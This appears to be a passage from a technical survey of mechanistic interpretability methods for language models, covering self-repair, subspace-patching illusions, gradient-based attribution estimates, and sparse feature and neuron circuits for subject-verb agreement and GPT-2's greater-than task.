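The experiments so far assume that removing or replacing a component reveals its importance. The Hydra effect, in which later layers make up for a missing one, weakens this assumption. McGrath and colleagues found that at layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the attention layer's direct effect and the compensation for its removal explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation at that depth came from MLP layers.

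McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers while the model completed facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs with smaller interventions on ordinary text. In several families of models, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If replacing a head's output lowers its direct effect by 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

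Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them.

Removing a head can lower the right token's logit by less than the head contributed, because the normalisation before the final matrix divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the logit is 15, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If the stream also shrinks enough for the normalisation to scale everything up by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79, so the measured drop is 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect averages around 30% of a head's direct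 effect. Setting a head's output to zero (zero ablation) is especially likely to cause it. In one head they examined closely, zero ablation shrank the stream on every token where the head mattered most.

MLP neurons supply another part of the repair. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Often a few neurons of this kind account for much of the repair in the final MLP layer. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt, so those found on one prompt don't reliably predict which will matter on another. When Rushing and Nanda identified the ten strongest repairing neurons on each token for a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among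 the ten on more than 16% of tokens.

It is less clear why models do this. McGrath and colleagues' model did it despite being trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and would be a natural explanation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may partly correct a running guess at the next token, so that a later head does a job that an earlier head has left undone. They also point to evidence against this, such as heads that seem to have no backup.

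Self-repair is usually incomplete, and a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so ablation often still finds the important ones. It is less reliable for borderline components, and especially for backups.

### A patch that opens its own path

Patching can also make an uninvolved layer look important. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when a researcher patches one direction in an activation vector instead of the whole vector.

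To illustrate the problem, suppose an MLP layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂. The value of h₁ is 1 when Mary's name comes first in the prompt and −1 when John's does, but no later layer uses it. The value of h₂ is 0 on every prompt, although changing it would affect later layers. The layer therefore passes no information about the order of the names to later layers.

Now take the activation (1, 0) from a Mary-first prompt and patch it into a John-first prompt, whose activation is (−1, 0). We patch only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The Mary-first activation has a projection of 1/√2 on v, and the John-first activation has −1/√2. The patch adds the difference, √2, times v, which is (1, 1). The result is (0, 1):

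| Part replaced | Patched activation | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| h₂ only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal only | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch has an effect. It takes the difference between the prompts from a coordinate that later layers don't use and moves half of it into h₂, which is normally constant. If later layers respond to h₂ in the right way, the output changes just as it would if the layer had been transmitting the order of the names.

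MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, W_out maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 stream dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of activation space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They applied it to the Mary-and-John task, patching between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. They tried MLP layer 8 (counting from 0), which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the residual stream just after it. The table gives the average fall in the right name's logit advantage. At 100% the advantage is gone, and a negative number means that it grew:

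| Patch | MLP layer 8 activations | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction, minus the part not read later | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the residual stream, "not read later" means not read by the three attention heads that mainly select the name. The direction trained there has a large effect in every test. In the MLP layer, the effect mostly disappears when the patch leaves out the part that W_out maps to zero, or when it replaces the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP weights with random numbers, so the direction's effect can't depend on anything the layer learned.

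They also consider the possibility that the layer does carry the information, in two subspaces that cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely because strong features that almost exactly cancel should be rare.

The same geometry helps explain the editing results. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found one-dimensional interventions that closely matched ROME edits across layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of the direction that W_out maps to zero, the interventions almost completely failed. An edit can work by creating a new path through a layer, whether or not the layer already stored the fact.

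Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Their main argument uses Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which turns an input x into hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The direction of the third hidden value carries the signal, and patching along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 correctly gives 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch gave only 1.8, so a plainly correct direction also looks illusory by this test.

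That number comes from leaving the trimmed vector at its shorter length. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it would make the problem worse, but rescaling it to length 1, as patching a one-dimensional subspace requires, brings the output back to 5. The test fails to single out the illusory direction with or without rescaling. That direction, the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ in this network, gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the two directions' roles. Their case for real models depends on treating an MLP layer and the residual stream as separate parts.

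Wu and colleagues also argue that the experiments failed to find anything, since the MLP direction made GPT-2 small choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that one component moving the logits halfway is significant, because several together could change the answer. The objection to the factual-recall experiment seems stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction there on a single pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer.

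The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 small. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they switched the answer in about 70% of cases by intervening on the residual stream and in 4% by intervening on the MLP layer. Whether the MLP direction is an illusion or just a weak result, someone who saw only the 46.7% would probably put the computation in the wrong place. Patching the whole activation is an easy check, but it would miss a real signal that something else in the layer cancels.

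### Newer models and unnatural activations

All of these experiments used older models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Pythia and Llama-7B in 2023, but factual recall has been found in similar places in at least some newer ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to four models. Two of them, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of always writing from left to right. All four have an early MLP site at the last subject token and a late attention site where the answer appears. The early peak is weaker in the diffusion models, which suggests that they spread recall over more of the network. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues in its title for a more scattered process than one block of middle layers.

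Recent work on self-repair has made backup heads easier to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the main name-selecting heads in GPT-2 small, then measures how much more each remaining head matters. The score is how often a method ranks a known backup above another head, so guessing would give 0.5. Ordinary one-at-a-time ablation scored 0.60 and the new method scored 0.94. The result is convincing for this circuit, but the experiment started from a known set of main heads and eight known backups, which researchers rarely have for a new behaviour.

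After an ablation, later layers may be responding to what is missing or only to the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in a vision model by comparing ablations with random changes of the same size at the same place. The later layers' compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, so the size of the disturbance alone can't explain it in that model.

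Opposing contributions may also be more common than the argument against cancelling subspaces assumes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites Oskin's study of 18 models, in which the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those for it. This doesn't show that layer 8 of GPT-2 small contains a cancelling pair, because the contributions are to the final logits and needn't come from the same MLP layer, but it does make cancellation harder to dismiss.

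The diagonal patch produces the activation (0, 1), which never occurs on a real prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention often produce activations unlike any the model forms naturally. This can happen when a researcher changes only one of several features that normally vary together. The difference from natural activations is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It is pernicious, in the paper's term, if it activates a hidden pathway that gives the expected answer but that the model doesn't normally use.

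Detecting an unusual activation is easier than deciding whether it matters. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's normal activations. It flags a patched activation if it lies more than 2 units from the mean, measured by a distance that accounts for how the dimensions vary together. But in 768 dimensions, an ordinary draw from a Gaussian lies about 28 such units from the mean, so unless the library rescales the distance, this threshold would flag nearly everything. The library calls a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output, but a patch that changes the right variable should have a large effect too. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that any such rule is hard to check because, in a real network, nobody knows in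 advance which successful interventions worked for the right reason.

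## Attributing subject–verb agreement one sentence at a time

Patching requires a separate run of the model for every activation, which is practical for layers but not for neurons. GPT-2 XL has 48 MLP layers of 6,400 neurons, so patching each neuron at each position of a 100-token prompt would take about 31 million runs. Researchers who work with neurons or features usually estimate the effects from gradients, which they can calculate for every activation at once.

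Subject–verb agreement has become a standard test of these estimates. An English verb in the present tense changes its form with the number of its subject, even if another noun comes in between. Unlike an athlete's sport, the answer follows a rule, so there should be something more compact than a lookup table to find. Researchers can also change one noun and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used four sentence structures:

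| Structure | Original sentence | Changed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents (are) | The parent (is) |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers (like) | The athlete that the manager (likes) |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like (does) | The athletes that the managers like (do) |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars (have) | The secretary near the cars (has) |

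### Estimating an intervention from gradients

Let a be the value of an activation on the original sentence and a′ its value on the changed one. The metric m is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the other form. Patching measures the activation's contribution directly:

contribution = m(a) − m(a′)

If there is no second sentence, researchers often set a′ to 0, which makes this a zero ablation.

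Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed the simplest estimate, which treats m as a straight line near the original value:

attribution patching = (a − a′) × (slope of m at a)

A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives the slopes for all activations at once, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass cover the whole model. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000 for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. He recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and then checking them by patching.

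Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope along a path:

IG = (a − a′) × (average slope of m on the line from a′ to a)

In practice researchers sample the line at about ten points, and each point needs its own backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, returned to a single slope but took it from a simplified model:

RelP = (a − a′) × (slope of m_frozen at a)

The simplified model freezes every nonlinear step at its ratio of output to input on the current sentence. If a neuron's total input on that sentence is p, its output is σ(p). The frozen neuron multiplies any input by the fixed ratio r = σ(p)/p. The model also fixes the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step, so its output on the current sentence is exactly the same as the real model's.

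With ReLU, the frozen ratio and the slope are both 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. With GELU, they can differ, even in sign. At a total input of −1, GELU's slope is about −0.08, but the ratio is about +0.16.

The two-neuron layer, B = 2 ReLU(a + c₁) − 3 ReLU(a + c₂) with a = 1, shows how far the estimates can differ from an intervention:

| | c = (−0.5, −5) | c = (−1.5, −5) |
|---|---|---|
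| Fall in B when A is removed | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 0 |
| IG from zero | 1 | 0 |
| RelP | 2 | 0 |
| Rise in B when A is doubled | 2 | 1 |

With c = (−0.5, −5), attribution patching uses only the slope at a = 1, while IG also includes the half of the path where the +2 neuron is off. RelP freezes the neuron in its active state, where B = 2(a − 0.5), and assigns a share of 2 to A and −1 to the rest of the input. The shares sum to B = 1, but A's share does not equal the effect of removing A.

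With c = (−1.5, −5), all three estimates match the ablation result, but none shows that A would matter if it were twice as strong.

IG matches removal here because the average slope times the distance always equals the change in m when a single activation moves along the path. Ten sample points only approximate the average slope. With points at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, IG would give 0.8.

IG scores can also differ from patching effects when researchers save time by moving many activations along the path together. Suppose a neuron computes the AND of two features, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and both features are present. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has a patching effect of 1. If both features rise from 0 together, the neuron switches on halfway and IG gives each a score of ½. The IG scores add up to the output of 1, but the patching effects add up to 2. Because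 the features act jointly, no set of scores can both match the patching effects and add up to the output.

The same conflict arises for RelP in gated MLP layers, where a frozen neuron still multiplies two readings. If the readings are 2 and 3, the output is 6. Multiplying each reading by its gradient also gives 6, so the two attributions add up to 12. RelP's half rule corrects this by halving the gradient at every such product, which makes each reading's attribution 3. The attributions then add up to the output, although setting either reading to zero would still remove the whole 6.

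The name "integrated gradients" refers to several calculations. Marks and colleagues vary the internal activations directly. Another version varies the input embeddings, recomputes the activations at each step, and multiplies the average slope by the activation's total change, even if the activation changed unevenly. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path, where the slope is 10, and rises to 1 in the second half, where the slope is 2. This version multiplies the average slope of 6 by the total change of 1 and gives 6. Conductance multiplies each step's slope by the activation's change during that step and adds the results, which gives 2.

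### How well the estimates work

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with real patching on the Mary-and-John task, using 100 pairs of prompts and eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP was also generally much better on the residual stream, and somewhat better on attention outputs.

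Each score in that comparison covers the whole output of a layer, so the result doesn't show how well RelP ranks individual neurons. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so if RelP doubled every effect, as it does in the first column of the table, its correlation would still be 1.

For a method that generates hypotheses, false negatives matter most. A researcher can check a suspiciously high score by patching the activation, but will probably never look at an activation that scores near zero. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of failure that cause significant false negatives in attribution patching, and proposes a corrected version. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching works well for most SAE features but underestimates effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they used IG with ten steps.

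### Circuits made of SAE features

Marks and colleagues studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. They rewrote activation vectors throughout each model as SAE features plus an error term:

x = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i + ε(x)

The error term ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Including it makes the equation exact, so the model's output stays the same and the analysis covers the whole computation. In Pythia-70M, the errors accounted for between 1% and 17% of the variance, depending on the layer.

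Every feature at every token position is a possible node, and so is every error term. Marks and colleagues scored the nodes with IG, averaged the scores over sentences and kept the nodes above a threshold. They scored each edge by multiplying the slope of the later node with respect to the earlier one, the slope of m with respect to the later node, and the change in the earlier node. They held the nodes in between fixed so that each edge represented only a direct connection.

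They then tested the circuit by setting every node outside it to its average value at that position. The faithfulness score is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the average metric when all nodes are at their averages. If the full model favours the right verb by 5 logits, the fully ablated model by 1 and the circuit by 4, the score is 3/4. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out nodes that favour the wrong verb.

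Completeness is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, so it should be low despite its name. A score of 0 means that the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit. This check is useful given the Hydra effect, because it gives any backup outside the circuit a chance to take over.

About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. When Marks and colleagues used what they called neurons as nodes, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half the performance. They caution that the comparison is unfair, because an error term is a whole vector but counts as one node.

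The circuits also depend on the error terms. Faithfulness dropped severely when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, and less when they removed those in the attention and MLP layers. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* describes the same problem in Gemma-2 2B, where ablating the residual-stream error nodes destroyed performance on agreement across a relative clause. The path from subject to verb in a given sentence can therefore include a node that has no interpretation.

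The scores also leave out the first third of each circuit. Marks and colleagues excluded it because early features tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

For agreement across a relative clause, raising the threshold left circuits small enough to read by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each had a faithfulness of 0.21. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and then promote matching verbs. Other features detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and attention carries the subject's number to the end of the clause. Gemma also has features that track the number of a noun phrase and stay active until the phrase ends.

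This is a plausible algorithm, and it isn't specific to one sentence structure. The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase shared more than 85% of their features. But the circuits that people could interpret recovered only about a fifth of the behaviour.

### Circuits made of neurons

In that comparison, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, including the coordinates of an MLP layer's output. Those coordinates come after W_out, which spreads the effect of each hidden unit over the whole residual stream, so the effect of one important hidden unit can appear in thousands of output coordinates. The large neuron circuits therefore don't necessarily show that hidden units are a poor unit for tracing.

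In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the hidden units themselves. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 MLP layers of 14,336 neurons each, for a total of about 459,000 neurons at every token position. For each of the four sentence structures, they ranked the neurons by average attribution on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top-ranked ones on 40 other pairs.

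With IG, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Circuits of SAE features were somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits, but using RelP instead of IG closed that gap. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on average over the four structures, and RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten. Neurons also need no error terms, since the MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions.

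The sparsity extends beyond Llama to Gemma-2-2B, where Arora and colleagues found a similar reduction of about 100 times. Neurons were again competitive with SAE features. The researchers suggest this is because the activation function tends to make features line up with neurons, whereas MLP outputs have no such preferred coordinates.

RelP's advantage may be specific to small units. Arora and colleagues also tested it on a benchmark whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers. The benchmark's error measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across circuits of different sizes. Averaged over five tasks, the error was 0.08 for both RelP and one form of plain attribution patching, 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of IG, and 0.74 for a random circuit.

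The comparison with SAE features may also depend on how researchers search for the circuit. Arora and colleagues ranked features by attribution and kept the highest. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* instead trains a mask to choose which features to keep, and finds smaller circuits than earlier methods did. The result for neurons still stands, but it is too soon to say which unit gives the smallest possible circuit.

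### What the 200 neurons are sufficient for

The 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuit relied heavily on the rest of the model. Attention layers aren't nodes in this graph, so they kept running and could still move information from the subject to the verb. The hundreds of thousands of other neurons stayed at their average values. Since all the sentences in a task share a structure, those averages can still encode, for example, that a noun comes second and a preposition third. The 200 neurons therefore mainly have to supply the information that varies between sentences.

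Other ablations would test something different. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks an ablation down into six choices, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to ablate nodes or the connections between them. No two of the earlier circuit studies it compares made the same six choices, so faithfulness scores from different studies may not measure the same thing.

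As in any patching experiment, the pair of sentences also determines which neurons can get a nonzero score. The word "cars" is plural in both versions of the sentence about secretaries, so a neuron that responds only to "cars" scores 0 on all three estimates, even if it strongly pushes the model towards "have".

The logit difference also leaves out neurons that raise "has" and "have" equally, though they may be the reason the model expects a verb at all. Using the probability of the right verb would include some of these neurons, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold. If the model is choosing between only two verbs, increasing the logit difference from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the right verb from 50% to 73%, but increasing it from 4 to 5 adds only about one percentage point.

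Arora and colleagues answer part of this objection with an unpaired test. They computed attribution from the original sentences alone, with a′ = 0, so a neuron's activation no longer had to differ between two sentences for the neuron to get a score. Neurons still gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP still did better than IG. This matters because most text has no matching second sentence to compare against.

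The unpaired test still used the difference between the two verb forms as its metric and took its sentences from the same four structures. Arora and colleagues also repeated it with zero ablation, which removes the help of average activations. Neurons were still the sparsest choice, and RelP was still better than IG. This supports the ranking of the methods but doesn't by itself show that 200 neurons are nearly enough without the averages.

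### What averaging removes

All these circuits are chosen by scores averaged over sentences. Suppose one neuron contributes 1 logit on 15 of the 300 training sentences and nothing on the others, while another contributes 0.05 on every sentence. Both average 0.05, so the circuit will include both or neither, even though the first may be essential for a particular noun and the second may hardly matter anywhere.

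The faithfulness score can hide similar differences because it averages the metric over sentences before dividing. If the full model favours the right verb by 4 logits on each of two sentences, and the circuit favours it by 8 on one and 0 on the other, both averages are 4. If the metric is 0 when the model is fully ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is 1, even though it favours neither verb on the second sentence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that unfaithfulness varies sharply from one input to another.

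Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separate this variation from the error that gradients introduce. They ran the exact intervention on every connection in GPT-2 small for every input in the Mary-and-John task. The effects varied widely between inputs, so poor estimates can't be the only cause. They argue that a component's importance is better understood as a random quantity that depends on the chosen input and its corrupted version than as a fixed property.

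Their wider experiments included subject–verb agreement and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They resampled each dataset 100 times and repeated the whole circuit search each time. The circuits were highly unstable across nearly all the sources of variation they tested. Their components were much larger than Arora and colleagues' neurons, so the 200-neuron circuits could be more stable, but checking this would require resampling them too.

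Part of the instability comes from turning scores into a list. If the cutoff is 0.05, a node that scores 0.051 on one sample and 0.049 on the next is included in the first circuit but not the second, although its role has hardly changed. The scores themselves appear more stable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), attributions from different groups of inputs had cosine similarities of about 0.95 to 0.99 for connections that two circuits shared, where 1 means the same pattern. The paper also warns that positive and negative scores can cancel when researchers add them over token positions, as Marks and colleagues do for text without a fixed structure.

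*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses conductance to make circuits more stable when the sample changes. Rephrasing is a harder problem because another wording of the same task can produce a substantially different circuit, and researchers can't test every wording. The paper concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable. That may be too pessimistic for subject–verb agreement, since Marks and colleagues found 85% overlap between two structures, though they found less overlap with the other two.

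Reporting each sentence's scores alongside the average would preserve more of this information. It would also produce hundreds of graphs, and someone would still have to find the rule that connects them.

### From a set of neurons to an explanation

Arora and colleagues examined by hand some of the neurons in a 500-neuron circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase. At the subject and the preposition after it, they mostly found neurons in the middle layers that represent the noun's number. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons were mostly in the final layers and related to the verb's number. A neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 29 responds before forms of "be".

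Other neurons are harder to describe. The highest-scoring neuron at the last word takes positive values on the English pronoun "it" and negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues describe it as a language-dependent neuron for singular nouns and third-person pronouns. Automatic descriptions are even less reliable. The one for the layer-17 neuron's positive values mentions words for qualities or categories, although the strongest examples are plural nouns.

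Labels like these show roughly where the model represents number and where it chooses a verb, but showing how the first set of neurons affects the second requires tracing the connections, or edges, between them. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges on each sentence, and scored the edges with RelP. They got the best results by counting only direct effects and leaving out paths through other MLP layers. A circuit with about 100,000 edges then reached over 80% faithfulness.

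This is weaker evidence about edges than it appears from the number. In the published procedure, a neuron leaves the circuit when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and the ablation formula then sets excluded neurons to their averages. The formula doesn't alter a single edge while leaving both its neurons in place. The test can therefore show that edge scores help to choose neurons, but it provides much less evidence about whether each edge has the right weight.

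An edge's weight also depends on the input, because another sentence can change the ratios that RelP freezes. Even a graph with every edge correct wouldn't show the conditions under which influence would follow a different path.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They propose grouping neurons and improving the automatic descriptions, and say that a later system of theirs does much of this. In a task about state capitals, they also changed the activations of labelled groups of neurons, and the output usually changed as the labels implied.

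Marks and colleagues tried a similar test with SAE features. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They then interpreted the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. In the 2024 version of the experiment, this raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 62% to 88%. The balanced set included female professors and male nurses, so their interpretations led to a correct prediction about cases not used to find the circuit.

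*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* suggests a more demanding test for agreement. The researchers studied several tasks, including agreement and detecting errors in dictionary keys, and used the algorithms they found to design inputs on which the full model failed in predictable ways. Correctly predicting such failures is better evidence of a general rule than a high faithfulness score on more sentences with the same structure.

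## Replacing the MLP with a transcoder in the greater-than task

In Arora and colleagues' graphs, the weight on an edge between two neurons can change with every sentence. Dunefsky and colleagues use transcoders to split such a weight into one number that changes with the input and another that doesn't. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small completes the second date with a year after 1711. This behaviour is useful for seeing what this split adds, because separate groups have studied it with neurons, transcoder features and cross-layer transcoder features.

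### Measuring the behaviour

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, generated prompts like this one by varying the noun, the century and the start year. Each prompt ends with the century, so the next token should be a two-digit number. They measured the model's answers in two ways:

probability difference = P(all years after the start year) − P(all other years)

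cutoff sharpness = P(the year after the start year) − P(the year before it)

The second metric is there because a model could do well on the first without using the start year. If it always answered 99, its probability difference would be perfect, but its cutoff sharpness would be 0 on almost every prompt.

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on the first metric and 6.0% on the second. The 6.0% is a stronger result than it seems, because the model spreads much of its probability over the 15 to 20 years after the start year, so no single year gets a large share. Other models can also do the task. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), three models in the 1-billion-parameter class gave a correct top answer 99.6% of the time.

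### Path patching back from the answer

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to study attention heads, changes a component's output along one route only. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add to a stream, the output is

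output = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

In a normal run, the four copies of x are equal. To test a route, we replace that route's copy with its value from a second prompt and keep the other three fixed. Suppose f₀(x) = x, f₁(y) = ReLU(y − 3), and x is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the second. The normal output is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Changing only x₁ lowers it to 3, so the direct effect of f₀ is 2. Changing only x₃ lowers it to 4, so the effect of f₀ through f₁ is 1. Ordinary patching of f₀ changes both x₁ and x₃ and lowers the output to 2.

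For the second prompt, Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01. A component that normally promotes years after 1732 will then promote years after 1701, including many wrong ones, so the probability difference will fall.

They started at the logits and worked backwards. First they patched the direct path to the logits from each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. MLP layers 8 to 11 (the last four, counting from 0) and one attention head in layer 9 had the largest effects. They then patched the paths into those MLP layers and found that the layers depend heavily on one another and on seven attention heads. The seven heads move the start year to the end of the prompt, and the MLP layers can't compare the two dates until this happens.

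Path patching also separates what each MLP layer contributes directly from what it contributes through the later ones. These are the falls in performance:

| MLP layer | Direct path patched | Paths through later MLP layers patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues used normal prompts as input to the circuit's paths and 01 prompts as input to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, or 89% of its normal value. When they swapped the inputs, it fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave wrong years more probability than correct ones.

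### What the neurons add, and what turns them on

This is strong evidence about where the comparison happens. But as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out, finding the parts that matter doesn't explain what they compute. Hanna and colleagues therefore patched the direct path to the logits from each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10. Most neurons had almost no effect.

They examined the important neurons with the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the model's final matrix to show which tokens it promotes. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. If it promotes years above 50, it does so for every start year that activates it, and only the strength varies. The cutoff for greater-than has to change with the start year, so no single neuron can compute it.

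Several neurons together can move it. Suppose neuron P lowers the logits of years 00–29 by 1 and raises all later years by 1, while neuron Q lowers years 00–59 by 1 and raises later years by 1:

| Start year | Activation of P | Activation of Q | 00–29 | 30–59 | 60–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 59 | 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 | +3 |

P has the same activation in both rows, but the sum has a different cutoff because Q responds to the start year. The real layer has neurons like P and neurons like Q. Hanna and colleagues found that many of the top neurons made fairly constant contributions across start years, including the fourth most important neuron, which always promotes later years. Adding up the contributions of the top ten neurons gave an imperfect version of greater-than, and adding up those of the top 100 or 200 gave a clear step just after the start year.

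They could not say how the layer sets the activations, the half of the problem that a transcoder might help with. Removing the two main directions of the stream entering the MLP layers barely changed the model's answers, even though the start years lay in order around a curve when projected onto those directions. Even removing from the attention heads' outputs all the start-year information that a linear method could extract lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

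The layers might compare two numbers, or they might look up a memorised list of later years for each start year. Other prompts give some evidence about which. With everything outside the circuit patched, GPT-2 recovered 98.8% of its performance on "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" (where YY is the start year's last two digits), and 88.9% on a similar sentence about prices. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, until Hanna and colleagues added another MLP layer and two more heads to the circuit. GPT-2 also uses the circuit on some prompts that it answers wrongly. If the war "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model still predicts a later year. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", it repeats YY. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic.

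Researchers now also use this circuit as a reference answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists MLP layers 8 to 11 as the "Greater-Than Computer" among the components that automated agents should find. An agent could match the list perfectly without explaining the comparison.

### How a transcoder works

A transcoder is a network with one hidden layer that learns to imitate an MLP layer. It takes the same input x and tries to produce the same output:

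z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Each hidden unit is a feature with activation z_i(x). The feature's encoder, a row of W_enc, determines what activates it. Its decoder, a column of W_dec, is the direction it adds to the residual stream. The two b terms are constants.

The training loss is

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i(x)

The first term is the squared error in imitating the layer. The second penalizes total activation, as in an SAE. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but usually makes the imitation worse.

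This is the formula for a plain MLP layer, apart from its constants and its choice of σ. But a transcoder is much wider, and few of its units are active at a time. A transcoder 32 times as wide as GPT-2 small's residual stream would have 24,576 features, compared with the MLP's 3,072 neurons.

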